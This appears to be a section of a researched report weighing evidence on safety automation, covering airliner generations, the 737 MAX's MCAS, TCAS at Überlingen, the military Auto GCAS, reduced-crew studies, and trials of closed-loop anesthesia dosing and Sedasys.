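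The fatal accident rate falls by 98 percent from the first row to the last. Automation does not explain all of this drop, because the rows describe different decades. The generation 1 figure comes from around 1981, and the generation 4 figure covers 2016 to 2025. Between those periods, engines became far more reliable, controllers gained better radar and alerts for aircraft flying too low, and airlines moved much of their emergency training into realistic simulators. During the 1980s, airlines also made crew resource management standard, which trains pilots to share information and to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture alongside technology.

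Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer, since both rates cover the last ten years. Generation 4 aircraft have less than a third of generation 3's fatal accident rate. But generation 3 aircraft are older, and some do different work. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counts for 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. According to Boeing, two of the aircraft were cargo jets more than 30 years old. An engine came off one jet's wing at takeoff, and the other jet veered off a runway in Hong Kong and struck a ground vehicle. The third aircraft was a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter near Washington. Fly-by-wire would not have prevented the engine loss or the helicopter collision.

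The result also depends on how Airbus classifies aircraft and accidents, and Airbus has an interest in the result because its own aircraft make 79 percent of generation 4 flights. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in generation 3. This is defensible because the MAX lacks the envelope protection that defines generation 4, but it adds two MAX crashes to the comparison group. Both manufacturers also leave out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not settled the cause.

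Accident rates by category are better evidence than total rates, because each technology targets a particular kind of accident. Envelope protection should reduce loss of control in flight, the largest category of fatal accident, and generation 4 aircraft have a rate of such accidents 91 percent below that of generation 3. For runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, the difference is 60 percent. If better training and newer airframes explained all of the improvement, the two differences would probably be more similar. Generation 4 has had no fatal terrain collision and no fatal loss of control in the last decade. It seems reasonable to credit terrain warning and envelope protection with a large part of the decline in the accidents they were built to prevent. These data are not enough to determine how large a part, because no one assigned the equipment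 to some airlines and withheld it from others.

All these figures come from aircraft with two pilots on board, so they are evidence only for adding automation to a crew.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows that a newer aircraft with more automation can have a worse safety record than the one it replaces. Boeing counts two hull losses for the MAX, both fatal, or 0.27 per million departures. The rate for the previous 737 family is about 0.16.

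Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To make the aircraft handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The software read one of the two vanes on the nose that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail for up to about ten seconds to push the nose down. The pilots could tilt the tail back with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

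In October 2018 a vane on a Lion Air MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the MCAS software more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. In March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the electric power to the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air at high speed. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

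The pilots had the authority to overrule MCAS, and the cutoff switches were within reach. A different crew had used them to save the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, after a third pilot riding in the cockpit suggested it. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the authority to overrule a system is of little use to pilots who don't know it is acting. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that crews would recognize the problem and respond within seconds, even though other alarms would be sounding.

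In both crashes, MCAS responded to a false measurement roughly as its designers intended it to respond to a nose that was too high. A closed-loop controller with a false measurement will keep correcting an error that does not exist. Nearly 400 MAX aircraft had the same weakness, so the two crashes are a case of common-cause failure.

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let it fly again in November 2020, it required software that compares readings from both vanes and shuts MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS may now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots must be able to counter it with the control column alone. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator. A month later, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose such safety-critical systems to the FAA.

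### TCAS and the collision at Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, is a last defense for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works without help from the ground:

1. About once a second it sends out a radio query. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude, and the delay of the reply gives the distance.
2. From successive replies it calculates how fast the two aircraft are closing, and divides distance by closing speed to get the time left before they meet.
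3. When that time falls below a threshold, it announces "traffic" so that the crew starts looking.
4. At a lower threshold it orders the crew to climb or descend, whichever gives more vertical separation. The units on the two aircraft exchange data so that one crew gets the order to climb and the other to descend.
5. It keeps checking, strengthens or reverses the order if necessary, and announces when the conflict is over.

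Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. At cruising altitude, the collision avoidance system issues an order about 35 seconds before the calculated closest approach, when the aircraft are still almost 9 nautical miles apart. Aircraft on nearly parallel courses can drift close together while the calculated time remains long, so the system also reacts when they come within a fixed distance of each other. It never orders a turn, because its antennas measure direction too crudely.

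When TCAS orders an avoidance maneuver, the pilots of most airliners fly it themselves. Newer aircraft, including some Airbus models, can fly it on autopilot while the crew watches. The maneuver itself can injure people. Boeing's list of accidents for 2025 includes two flights on which someone was seriously injured when the aircraft responded to a TCAS order.

TCAS also has limits. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, which is how an executive jet and a Brazilian airliner collided over the Amazon in 2006. It gives no climb or descend orders close to the ground, where an order to descend could cause a crash. In the Washington collision of January 2025, which killed 67 people, the airliner's crew heard the traffic announcement about 20 seconds before impact, but the airliner was too low for TCAS to issue an order.

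A flight crew can receive contradictory orders from the controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS), and must then decide which to follow. This happened on the night of July 1, 2002, when a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty at the Zurich center was working two screens while a colleague rested, and technicians had taken the main telephone line and part of his conflict-warning system out of service. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend.

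The Tupolev's crew were already descending and obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction. The cargo crew followed the TCAS instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions because his screen did not show them.

The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller, so this was not simply a case of people overriding a better machine. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Even if both had ignored it, the Tupolev would probably have passed below the cargo jet, which the controller had left at its altitude. German investigators found that the rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted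 TCAS, and about 100 people were hurt.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. A later software version was also better at reversing an order when one aircraft does not comply. The rule gives TCAS priority for a few seconds, and only on how to avoid a collision, because it then has more recent altitude data than the controller and has already coordinated with the other aircraft. This depends on both sides wanting to avoid a collision, and an enemy aircraft would not run a cooperative transponder or accept the maneuver assigned to it.

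### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than terrain warning by flying the escape maneuver itself. Fighter pilots need this more than airline crews do because acceleration in hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make them lose consciousness, leaving them unable to respond to an alarm. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, also lists disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload among the causes of ground collisions.

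The system takes the aircraft's position from GPS and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up hard. The system takes over only when that escape path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground. It then flies the maneuver and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear. A conscious pilot can override it.

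The engineers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot's mission, and to prevent collisions. This order follows from how pilots behave. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose to stay beneath radar, and if the system took control on every low pass, they would switch it off and lose its protection. The system therefore waits until roughly the last second and a half before a recovery becomes impossible. This keeps nuisance activations rare, because by then a conscious pilot who was aware of the ground would almost certainly have pulled up.

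Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one case in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training maneuver. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. The pilot later met the engineers and test pilots who had flight-tested the system.

The latest official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reports that the service is expanding and upgrading the system on its F-16s but gives no newer total.

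Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. That judgment is nearly certain when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but weaker when he was merely distracted, since he might have looked up in time. The count of saves also lacks a denominator, such as flying hours, and leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground, which make up 75 percent of all F-16 pilot deaths. This is the developer's estimate, and a dozen saves cannot confirm it. The laboratory's figures for aircraft losses are less consistent. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of losses to terrain collisions, while another of the laboratory's pages puts the share for the F-16 at roughly half.

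Even with those reservations, Auto GCAS is the strongest military case for taking control away from a person. Its only aim is to avoid hitting the ground, which everyone on the pilot's side shares. The terrain is fixed and mapped, so the system doesn't have to contend with deception. In the worst cases, the fair comparison is with an unconscious pilot, and almost any working device would do better. The system takes control for only a few seconds, so a pilot who recovers gets the aircraft back.

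Each of these advantages has a limit in combat. An enemy can jam or falsify GPS signals, which could mislead the system unless other sensors correct the position. A stored map may not show a new mast. More importantly, the system never has to determine whether something is hostile. Weber reports that the laboratory has also built a similar system for avoiding mid-air collisions and combined the two. The combined system has to account for moving aircraft, but it still doesn't have to identify enemies. The record of Auto GCAS is therefore good evidence for automatic rescue but tells us very little about AI pilots in air combat.

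### Flying with fewer pilots

If automation prevents so many accidents, airlines might be able to fly with fewer pilots. Manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider reducing crews in two stages. In the first, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, and in the second a single pilot would fly the whole trip. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether either arrangement could be as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

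*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) presents the findings from the first stage. It draws on a literature review, industry interviews, a large survey and two experiments in Airbus simulators. One experiment studied sleepiness, fatigue and boredom, and the other studied normal flight and failures. In both, one pilot was in charge for up to two and a half hours while the other rested.

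Some results favored letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests. Crews handled an engine fire as well during a solo stretch as during an ordinary one, and pilots who had just woken up did not perform measurably worse. Rutten and colleagues warn, however, that few pilots took part, and by the rule of three, a trial that small cannot rule out rare failures. Earlier research also suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator crews found it hard to work as a team again after an emergency interrupted the rest, and most pilots in the failure trials found it hard to wait out the fixed recovery period before the woken pilot could take part.

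The second pilot's hardest functions to replace were simple ones. In a simulation study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. A pilot can see closed eyes, sweating or odd control inputs, and can ask a question. Cameras and heart-rate sensors are not yet as good at detecting incapacity, especially when it is partial. A second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone initially chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew caught the mistake only when the resting pilot returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, since healthy pilots take one about every two hours and a solo pilot would have to stay strapped in.

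EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", which is a weaker finding than that solo cruising is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, so the study could not test whether those systems would remedy the shortcomings of current cockpits. But the burden of proof is on those who want to change a system in which fatal accidents are already extremely rare.

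EASA has since turned its rulemaking to "smart cockpit" technology, such as monitoring of pilots' alertness, for use with two pilots on board. It will consider smaller crews only if that technology proves beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) describes the question as awaiting further research and new technology.

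IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the ICAO Assembly that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues. Both organizations have jobs as well as safety at stake. Meanwhile, EASA continues to prepare for more automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, as developers demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne, the agency was moving toward AI requirements specific to each area of aviation.

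In the same month, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two (National Law Review, *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, 2026). The FAA cited falsified training records, among other violations, and an accident rate about twice that of a comparison group. Both groups consisted of jets flown by a single pilot, so the comparison does not measure how much safety a second pilot adds.

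## Automated drug control in anesthesia

Anesthesia researchers have tested automated drug control in dozens of randomized trials, but nobody ran such trials for terrain warning in airliners. In the anesthesia trials, a computer set the drug doses for randomly chosen surgical patients, and an anesthetist set them for the rest. In most trials the computer kept patients' readings closer to the target, but it is much less clear whether those patients fared any better.

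General anesthesia usually has three parts. The patient must be unconscious, the body must not react strongly to the surgery, and for many operations the muscles must be slack. Anesthetists often use a separate intravenous drug for each: propofol for unconsciousness, remifentanil (a short-acting opioid) for pain, and rocuronium to relax the muscles. With too little propofol, a patient may wake during the operation, unable to move or speak because of the rocuronium. Too much propofol can lower blood pressure, and some researchers suspect that it contributes to confusion and memory problems afterward, especially in older people.

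### How the loop works

Most automated systems rely on the bispectral index, or BIS, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the electrical activity under a sensor on the forehead. A fully awake person scores close to 100, and 0 means no detectable brain activity. The usual target range for surgery is 40 to 60. The system then works by closed-loop control, like an autopilot holding an altitude:

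1. The monitor produces a new BIS value every few seconds.
2. Software filters out unreliable values and compares the rest with the target, often 50.
3. A controller calculates how much to change the propofol dose.
4. A pump changes the infusion.
5. The drug takes effect, the BIS shifts, and the cycle repeats.

Propofol takes time to act, so a controller that responded fully to every reading would keep overshooting. Designers deal with this in different ways. CONCERT-CL, a Chinese system that Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) tested in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, averages the BIS over three minutes and assigns each band of values a propofol concentration. If the BIS stays outside 45 to 55 for about three minutes, the software revises those concentrations. A system that Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) used in *Anesthetic Management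 Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* has a standard industrial controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese system that adapts to the individual patient. As the patient falls asleep, the software pairs each BIS value with the propofol concentration in the brain, which it always estimates from the dose and the patient's characteristics. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the pairs and reads off the concentration that should hold this patient at a BIS of 45.

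### Pain relief, muscle relaxation and safety limits

Remifentanil is harder to automate because no monitor in wide use measures pain in an unconscious patient. Joosten's controller treats a rise in BIS as a sign of painful stimulation. It changes only the remifentanil if BIS is slightly off target, and both drugs if it is further off.

The Japanese system uses the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other. The more remifentanil a patient has, the less propofol it takes to hold the BIS at 45, but the saving shrinks with each increase. With x for the remifentanil concentration and y for the propofol concentration needed, the software fits the curve

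y = c/(x − a) + b

where b is a floor that no amount of remifentanil can take the propofol requirement below. At the bend of the curve, where the slope is −1, the requirement is √c above that floor. The software aims for the remifentanil concentration at which the requirement is only 20 percent of √c above the floor, because more opioid would then achieve little.

A third method measures the body's stress response. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, used an index calculated from small variations in the heartbeat. Their software increases the remifentanil infusion when the index drops below 50 and reduces it when the index is above 75.

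Muscle relaxation is easier to measure. A monitor sends four electrical pulses to a nerve in the arm and counts how many produce a twitch. The Japanese system adjusts the rocuronium to keep the count at one.

All these systems have limits that override the main calculation, and the limits show which error the designers feared more. For sedation, they were more afraid that the patient would wake up. The Japanese system gradually increases the propofol when the BIS signal is poor, and it never sets the target concentration below 1.4 micrograms per milliliter, or 1.0 for patients aged 80 and over. For the opioid in Hureau's trial, they were more afraid that blood pressure would collapse. The software stops the remifentanil if the upper blood pressure reading drops below 80 or the heart rate below 45. When the pressure is between 80 and 100, it reduces the dose in proportion to the fall, so a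 drop from 100 to 90 halves the infusion. No rule based on the stress index can override these limits.

### How researchers score a controller

Researchers score a controller by how closely the BIS follows the target. For each reading they calculate a performance error, and then summarize the errors:

performance error = (measured BIS − target BIS) / target BIS × 100

bias = median of the performance errors

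inaccuracy = median of the performance errors, ignoring their signs

wobble = median distance between each performance error and the bias

global score = (inaccuracy + wobble) / share of time with BIS between 40 and 60

A lower global score is better. Here is an invented series of five readings, equally spaced in time, with a target of 50:

| BIS reading | Performance error | Error without sign | Distance from bias |
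|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | −12 | 12 | 6 |
| 47 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| 40 | −20 | 20 | 14 |
| 52 | +4 | 4 | 10 |
| 62 | +24 | 24 | 30 |
| **Median** | **−6** | **12** | **10** |

The bias of −6 means this patient was typically under slightly deeper anesthesia than intended. Four of the five readings are between 40 and 60, so the global score is (12 + 10) / 0.8, or 27.5.

Suppose the last reading had been 95, which would suggest that the patient was awake. Its performance error rises to +90, but all three medians stay the same and four of the five readings are still in range, so the global score is still 27.5. Medians are useful because a stray reading does not distort them, but for the same reason they can hide a brief failure that matters more than the rest of the record.

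### Trials of automated dosing

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients in three Chinese hospitals to automatic control of propofol by CONCERT-CL or to manual control, and analyzed 175. The BIS was between 40 and 60 for 84.1 percent of the time under automatic control and 79.9 percent under manual control. In an operation with 200 minutes of maintenance, about the average, the difference is roughly 8 minutes. The global score was 22.2 under automatic control and 27.2 under manual control. Average BIS was 47.55 and 47.57, respectively, and doctors removed the breathing tube about nine minutes after the infusion ended in both groups.

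The automatic system achieved its small advantage by adjusting the drugs far more often than anesthetists did, about 32 times an hour compared with 7. No anesthetist could keep up that rate while doing anything else, and relief from this work may be the system's main benefit. The researchers registered the trial only after it was over, so readers cannot check the reported outcomes against a plan published in advance.

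The Japanese trial produced a larger difference. Nagata and colleagues randomized patients at five hospitals and analyzed 119. All three parts of the anesthetic were adequate for 87.2 percent of the operation under automatic control and 65.2 percent under manual control. Most of the gap comes from muscle relaxation:

| Share of operating time with adequate control | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
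| Sedation | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain relief | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| Sedation and pain relief together | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| All three together | 87.2% | 65.2% |

Excluding muscle relaxation, the advantage shrinks from 22 percentage points to 6. Nagata and colleagues consider relaxation the least important of the three and note that many operations do not need it to be constant. Their standard was also strict, rating any twitch count other than one as inadequate. An anesthetist who saw two twitches during a stage that did not require slack muscles, and sensibly left the dose unchanged, would have been rated inadequate.

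The trial's official conclusion is only that the automatic system was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the anesthetists by more than a preset margin of 5 percentage points. Nagata and colleagues explain that they tested for non-inferiority partly to avoid causing anxiety among anesthetists, some of whom fear for their jobs. Their figures would support a claim of superiority on the combined measure.

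They also counted adverse events up to 48 hours after surgery, whatever the cause. These affected 54 of 60 patients (90 percent) in the automatic group and all 60 in the manual group, a statistically significant difference. None was severe. The total is a weak measure of safety, however, when almost every patient has some adverse event. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), a later trial by an overlapping team, reported adverse events in 92.3 percent of patients with automatic fluid control and 77.5 percent with manual control. That difference was not statistically significant, and most of the events were ordinary pain after surgery.

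Matsuki's trial tested only the automation of fluids. In both groups, the same automated system gave the anesthetic drugs, and a pump gave a drug to raise blood pressure whenever the average pressure fell below 65. Software also decided when to speed up the drip in one group, and anesthetists decided in the other. Pressure stayed at 65 or above for 82.0 percent of the time with automatic fluids and 79.9 percent with manual fluids. The data were compatible with the automatic system being up to 4.7 points worse, so it narrowly passed the non-inferiority test, which had a limit of 5 points. In 5 of 39 patients, five doses in a row failed to raise the pressure enough, and the anesthetist took over as the protocol required.

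Hureau's trial of remifentanil shows more clearly how much the results of automation can depend on the people nearby. It involved 52 patients having burns cut away and skin grafted at a hospital in Lille that had developed both the stress index and the software. Patients in the automatic group received 18 percent less remifentanil, which the researchers admit may make no clinical difference. Pain afterward was similar in both groups.

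Clinicians interrupted the automatic mode in 9 of the 26 patients (35 percent) to give an extra dose because the patient was reacting to the surgery. They did so twice in four of these patients. An engineer also stood by in case the software malfunctioned. Hureau and colleagues therefore measured how well the software and anesthetist performed together.

In the trial, automation seems to have shortened episodes of abnormal heart rate or blood pressure, but it did not reduce the number of patients who had them. The summary reports that patients spent 4.2 percent of the time with abnormal readings in the automatic group, against 19.4 percent in the manual group. These figures are medians for only the patients who had at least one episode, 12 in the automatic group and 8 in the manual group.

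### What the reviews found

Two reviews that pooled trials found that automated control kept patients in the target range longer. *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (Brogi, Cyr and colleagues, 2017) included 36 trials of automated medical control, 15 of them on anesthetic drugs. In those 15, automation increased the time in the target range by between 12 and 23 percentage points. *Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia* (Pasin, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 trials with 1,284 patients and found a gain of about 15 percentage points and recovery that was 1.6 minutes faster.

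The largest recent review of BIS-guided systems, by Felippe and colleagues in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2026, covers 17 trials and 1,898 patients. Eichhorn's (2026) *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* reports that time within 10 units of the target rose by 17.6 percent. Patients spent less time too deeply anesthetized (BIS below 40) but no more time too lightly anesthetized (above 60). *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*, a trade-press account of the same review in Medical Dialogues, reports that doctors could remove the breathing tube 1.7 minutes sooner on average.

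These reviews draw on overlapping sets of trials, so they do not independently confirm each other. Brogi and Pasin also found large differences between the trials they combined, so the averages do not predict how well a particular system will perform. CONCERT-CL's gain of 4 points, for example, was well below all of the averages. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024) were more guarded in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, which covers 32 studies of several kinds of drug. They judged most of the studies to be at moderate or high risk of bias, and the certainty of the evidence to be low or very low for most outcomes.

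Automation may also make care more uniform. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) cites a trial at several hospitals in which control of BIS and heart rate varied significantly between hospitals when anesthetists set the doses, but hardly varied with automatic dosing. A hospital with weaker staff or heavier workloads might therefore gain more from automation than the average hospital.

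### The signal as its own judge

In nearly all these trials, the researchers scored the controller on the same signal it used to set the dose. Anesthetists in the manual groups usually had BIS monitors too, but they also responded to blood pressure, movement and the progress of the operation. If the BIS is wrong, an anesthetist who recognizes the problem and departs from the target scores worse than a controller that keeps to it.

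The BIS can be badly wrong. *Response of Bispectral Index to Neuromuscular Block in Awake Volunteers* (Schuller et al., 2015) describes an experiment in which ten volunteers received muscle relaxants but no anesthetic. They were fully awake, but the index dropped into the 40s in some of them, apparently because the monitor relies partly on electrical activity from the forehead muscles. By the measure used in the trials, those volunteers would have counted as adequately anesthetized. An automated system that gives both propofol and rocuronium could in principle relax the muscles, record a lower BIS and reduce the propofol. The minimum propofol concentration in the Japanese system is a sensible defense against this.

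That defense lowers the system's score. In the one patient who was adequately sedated less than 80 percent of the time, the propofol was at its minimum and the BIS was still below the target range. The software kept the drug going because its designers preferred overly deep anesthesia to a patient waking up. Anesthetists have the same preference, so some of the deep anesthesia in the manual groups may have been a deliberate safety margin. The score penalizes a BIS of 38 and a BIS of 62 about equally, although patients would regard the two errors differently.

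Another difficulty is that these trials can blind patients but not the anesthetist, who knows who or what is setting the dose. In the Japanese trial, time also counted as inadequate if the anesthetist judged the sedation unsuitable, so a doctor's trust or distrust of the machine could have affected its score. Anesthetists in the manual group may have been more attentive than usual because they knew every BIS value was being recorded, which would have led to an underestimate of the benefit of automation.

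### Effects on recovery

BIS is a surrogate measure, used in place of the outcomes patients care about: whether they survive, stay unaware during surgery and think well afterward. Two trials of closed-loop anesthesia measured thinking and memory as their main outcome.

Joosten and colleagues enrolled 90 patients aged 60 or over in Brussels. In one group, three separate automated controllers managed the anesthetic drugs, the fluids and the ventilator, while anesthetists managed the other group by hand. A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point test of thinking and memory had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the automated group. The difference was statistically significant in the planned analysis, but not in a reanalysis that adjusted for each patient's score before surgery. The researchers found no difference between the groups on separate tests of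 working memory, verbal memory and the ability to suppress automatic responses, or in complications or length of stay.

Even if the one-point difference is real, the study's design makes it hard to attribute to the controllers. Three specialists in closed-loop systems treated all the patients in the automated group, while other anesthetists treated the manual group. Every patient in the automated group also had an arterial line and continuous monitoring of the heart's output, which were optional in the manual group. The groups therefore differed in staff and information as well as in automation. The specialists also overrode the system's upper limit for propofol in 9 patients and for remifentanil in 13.

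The second trial was larger and simpler. *Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion of Propofol* (Mahr et al., 2021) compared automatic and manual dosing of propofol and remifentanil in 204 patients over 50. The automatic system kept the BIS in range 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for manual dosing, and used less propofol. Within three days of surgery, 13 percent of the automatic group and 16 percent of the manual group had a marked decline on at least three test scores. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 62 percent reduction in risk to a 57 percent increase.

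The trials have not yet shown that tighter control of the BIS gives patients a benefit they would notice, apart from waking a minute or two sooner. They do not rule out a benefit either, because they are too small to detect a modest improvement in memory and far too small to measure any effect on deaths.

### What the anesthetist still does

When dosing is automatic, the anesthetist still does much of the work. This includes deciding whether the patient is fit for surgery, choosing the drugs and targets, placing the breathing tube, and dealing with bleeding, allergic reactions and equipment faults. Nagata and colleagues say that their system cannot replace the anesthetist and that a trained specialist should monitor it continuously. The software also responds only after the readings have changed, whereas an anesthetist who learns from the surgeon that a painful step is coming can give more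 opioid beforehand.

Patient selection also kept the trials within narrow operating conditions, the situations a system was designed and tested for. The Japanese trial excluded heart surgery, pregnancy and patients with epidurals, and included only four people with severe general illness. Matsuki and colleagues accepted only fairly healthy patients whose expected blood loss was under a liter. They warn that their fluid controller could do harm in heart failure. A failing heart pumps less blood with each beat, which the software would treat as a shortage of fluid. It would then give more fluid to a heart that could not cope with the fluid already there. The anesthetist in Cook and Woods's case made a similar error in the opposite direction.

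Ordinary faults also caused the rocuronium loop to fail in three of Matsuki's patients. In one the pump indicated a blockage, in another propofol flowed backward into the line, and in the third someone had attached an electrode incorrectly and the patient moved. None was harmed, because the operation was almost over or an anesthetist took control. According to Seger and Cannesson, the United States had not approved any fully automated system of this kind for commercial use as of 2020. In 2023, before the system went on sale in Japan, the national society of anesthesiologists issued guidelines that set conditions for hospitals and users.

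### The withdrawal of Sedasys

The best-known American attempt to automate sedation was Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson that gave propofol for colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Regulators rejected it in 2010 but approved it in 2013 for healthy adults who needed only light to moderate sedation. The company stopped selling it in 2016.

Sedasys was more cautious than a full closed loop. A clinician set the dose, and the machine could not raise it by itself. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and regularly asked the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If the patient stopped responding or the oxygen level dropped, the machine reduced or stopped the propofol.

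In the main trial, which Pambianco and colleagues published in 2011, 1,000 patients received either Sedasys or the usual sedation. The Sedasys group had fewer and shallower drops in oxygen and recovered faster. But Sedasys gave propofol, while the patients in the other group were given a benzodiazepine and an opioid by a person, and those drugs wear off more slowly. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the automation from the effect of the drugs.

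Johnson & Johnson withdrew the machine because it sold poorly, not because it had harmed patients. Sales probably suffered because anesthesiologists' organizations had opposed the machine and many doctors wanted deeper sedation than it was allowed to provide. Regulators also required an anesthesia professional to be immediately available, which reduced the savings that were the main reason to buy it. The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the machine was safe, but it does show that a safety rule requiring a specialist nearby can remove much of the financial reason to automate.

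### How anesthesia became safer

Anesthesia has a reputation as the safest branch of medicine. The US Institute of Medicine estimated that the death rate fell from two per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. Some researchers dispute the size of the fall, because studies define an anesthetic death differently and their patients differ in health. Automatic dosing cannot explain the fall, since hardly any hospital used closed-loop systems at the time.

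Much of the work began with concern about human error. The 82 percent figure that Cook and Woods cite comes from *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), for which Cooper and colleagues adapted a method from the study of aviation accidents. They interviewed 47 anesthesiologists at a Boston teaching hospital and collected reports of 359 preventable incidents. Common ones included breathing tubes coming loose, wrong gas settings and syringe mix-ups. Equipment failure accounted for only 14 percent.

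The profession made these errors harder to commit and easier to notice, rather than replacing the anesthetist with automation. Manufacturers built machines that could not deliver a gas mixture with too little oxygen, and added alarms for loose breathing tubes. In 1985 Harvard's hospitals adopted minimum standards that required an anesthetist to stay in the room and to monitor breathing and circulation continuously. National standards followed a year later, and by 1990 they included the pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that measures oxygen in the blood.

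Harvard's own record is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. A 1989 study by John Eichhorn counted ten major accidents due solely to anesthesia among 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards, and one among 244,000 afterward. The old rate would have produced about three accidents in the later period, so the drop to one could have been luck.

The pulse oximeter had a much stronger test, in which Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 patients at five Danish hospitals to anesthesia with or without the device. Staff who had it detected low oxygen 19 times as often. Yet 10 percent of patients with the oximeter had complications after surgery, against 9.4 percent without it, and the trial showed no reduction in deaths. Few anesthetists saw this as a reason to give up the device, because the accidents it should prevent are extremely rare. At Harvard's old rate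 of one in 75,700, a trial of that size would most likely include no such accident in either group. The 17 trials of automatic dosing in Felippe's review had fewer than a tenth as many patients.

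## Statistical prediction, cancer screening and driving

Autopilots and drug pumps mostly keep a quantity near a target that a person has chosen. Much military work instead requires judgment, such as deciding what an object is or what someone will do next. Civilian fields also provide evidence about machines that make such judgments. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert opinion since the 1950s, a large Swedish trial has tested AI in breast cancer screening, and driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers.

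### Formulas against experts

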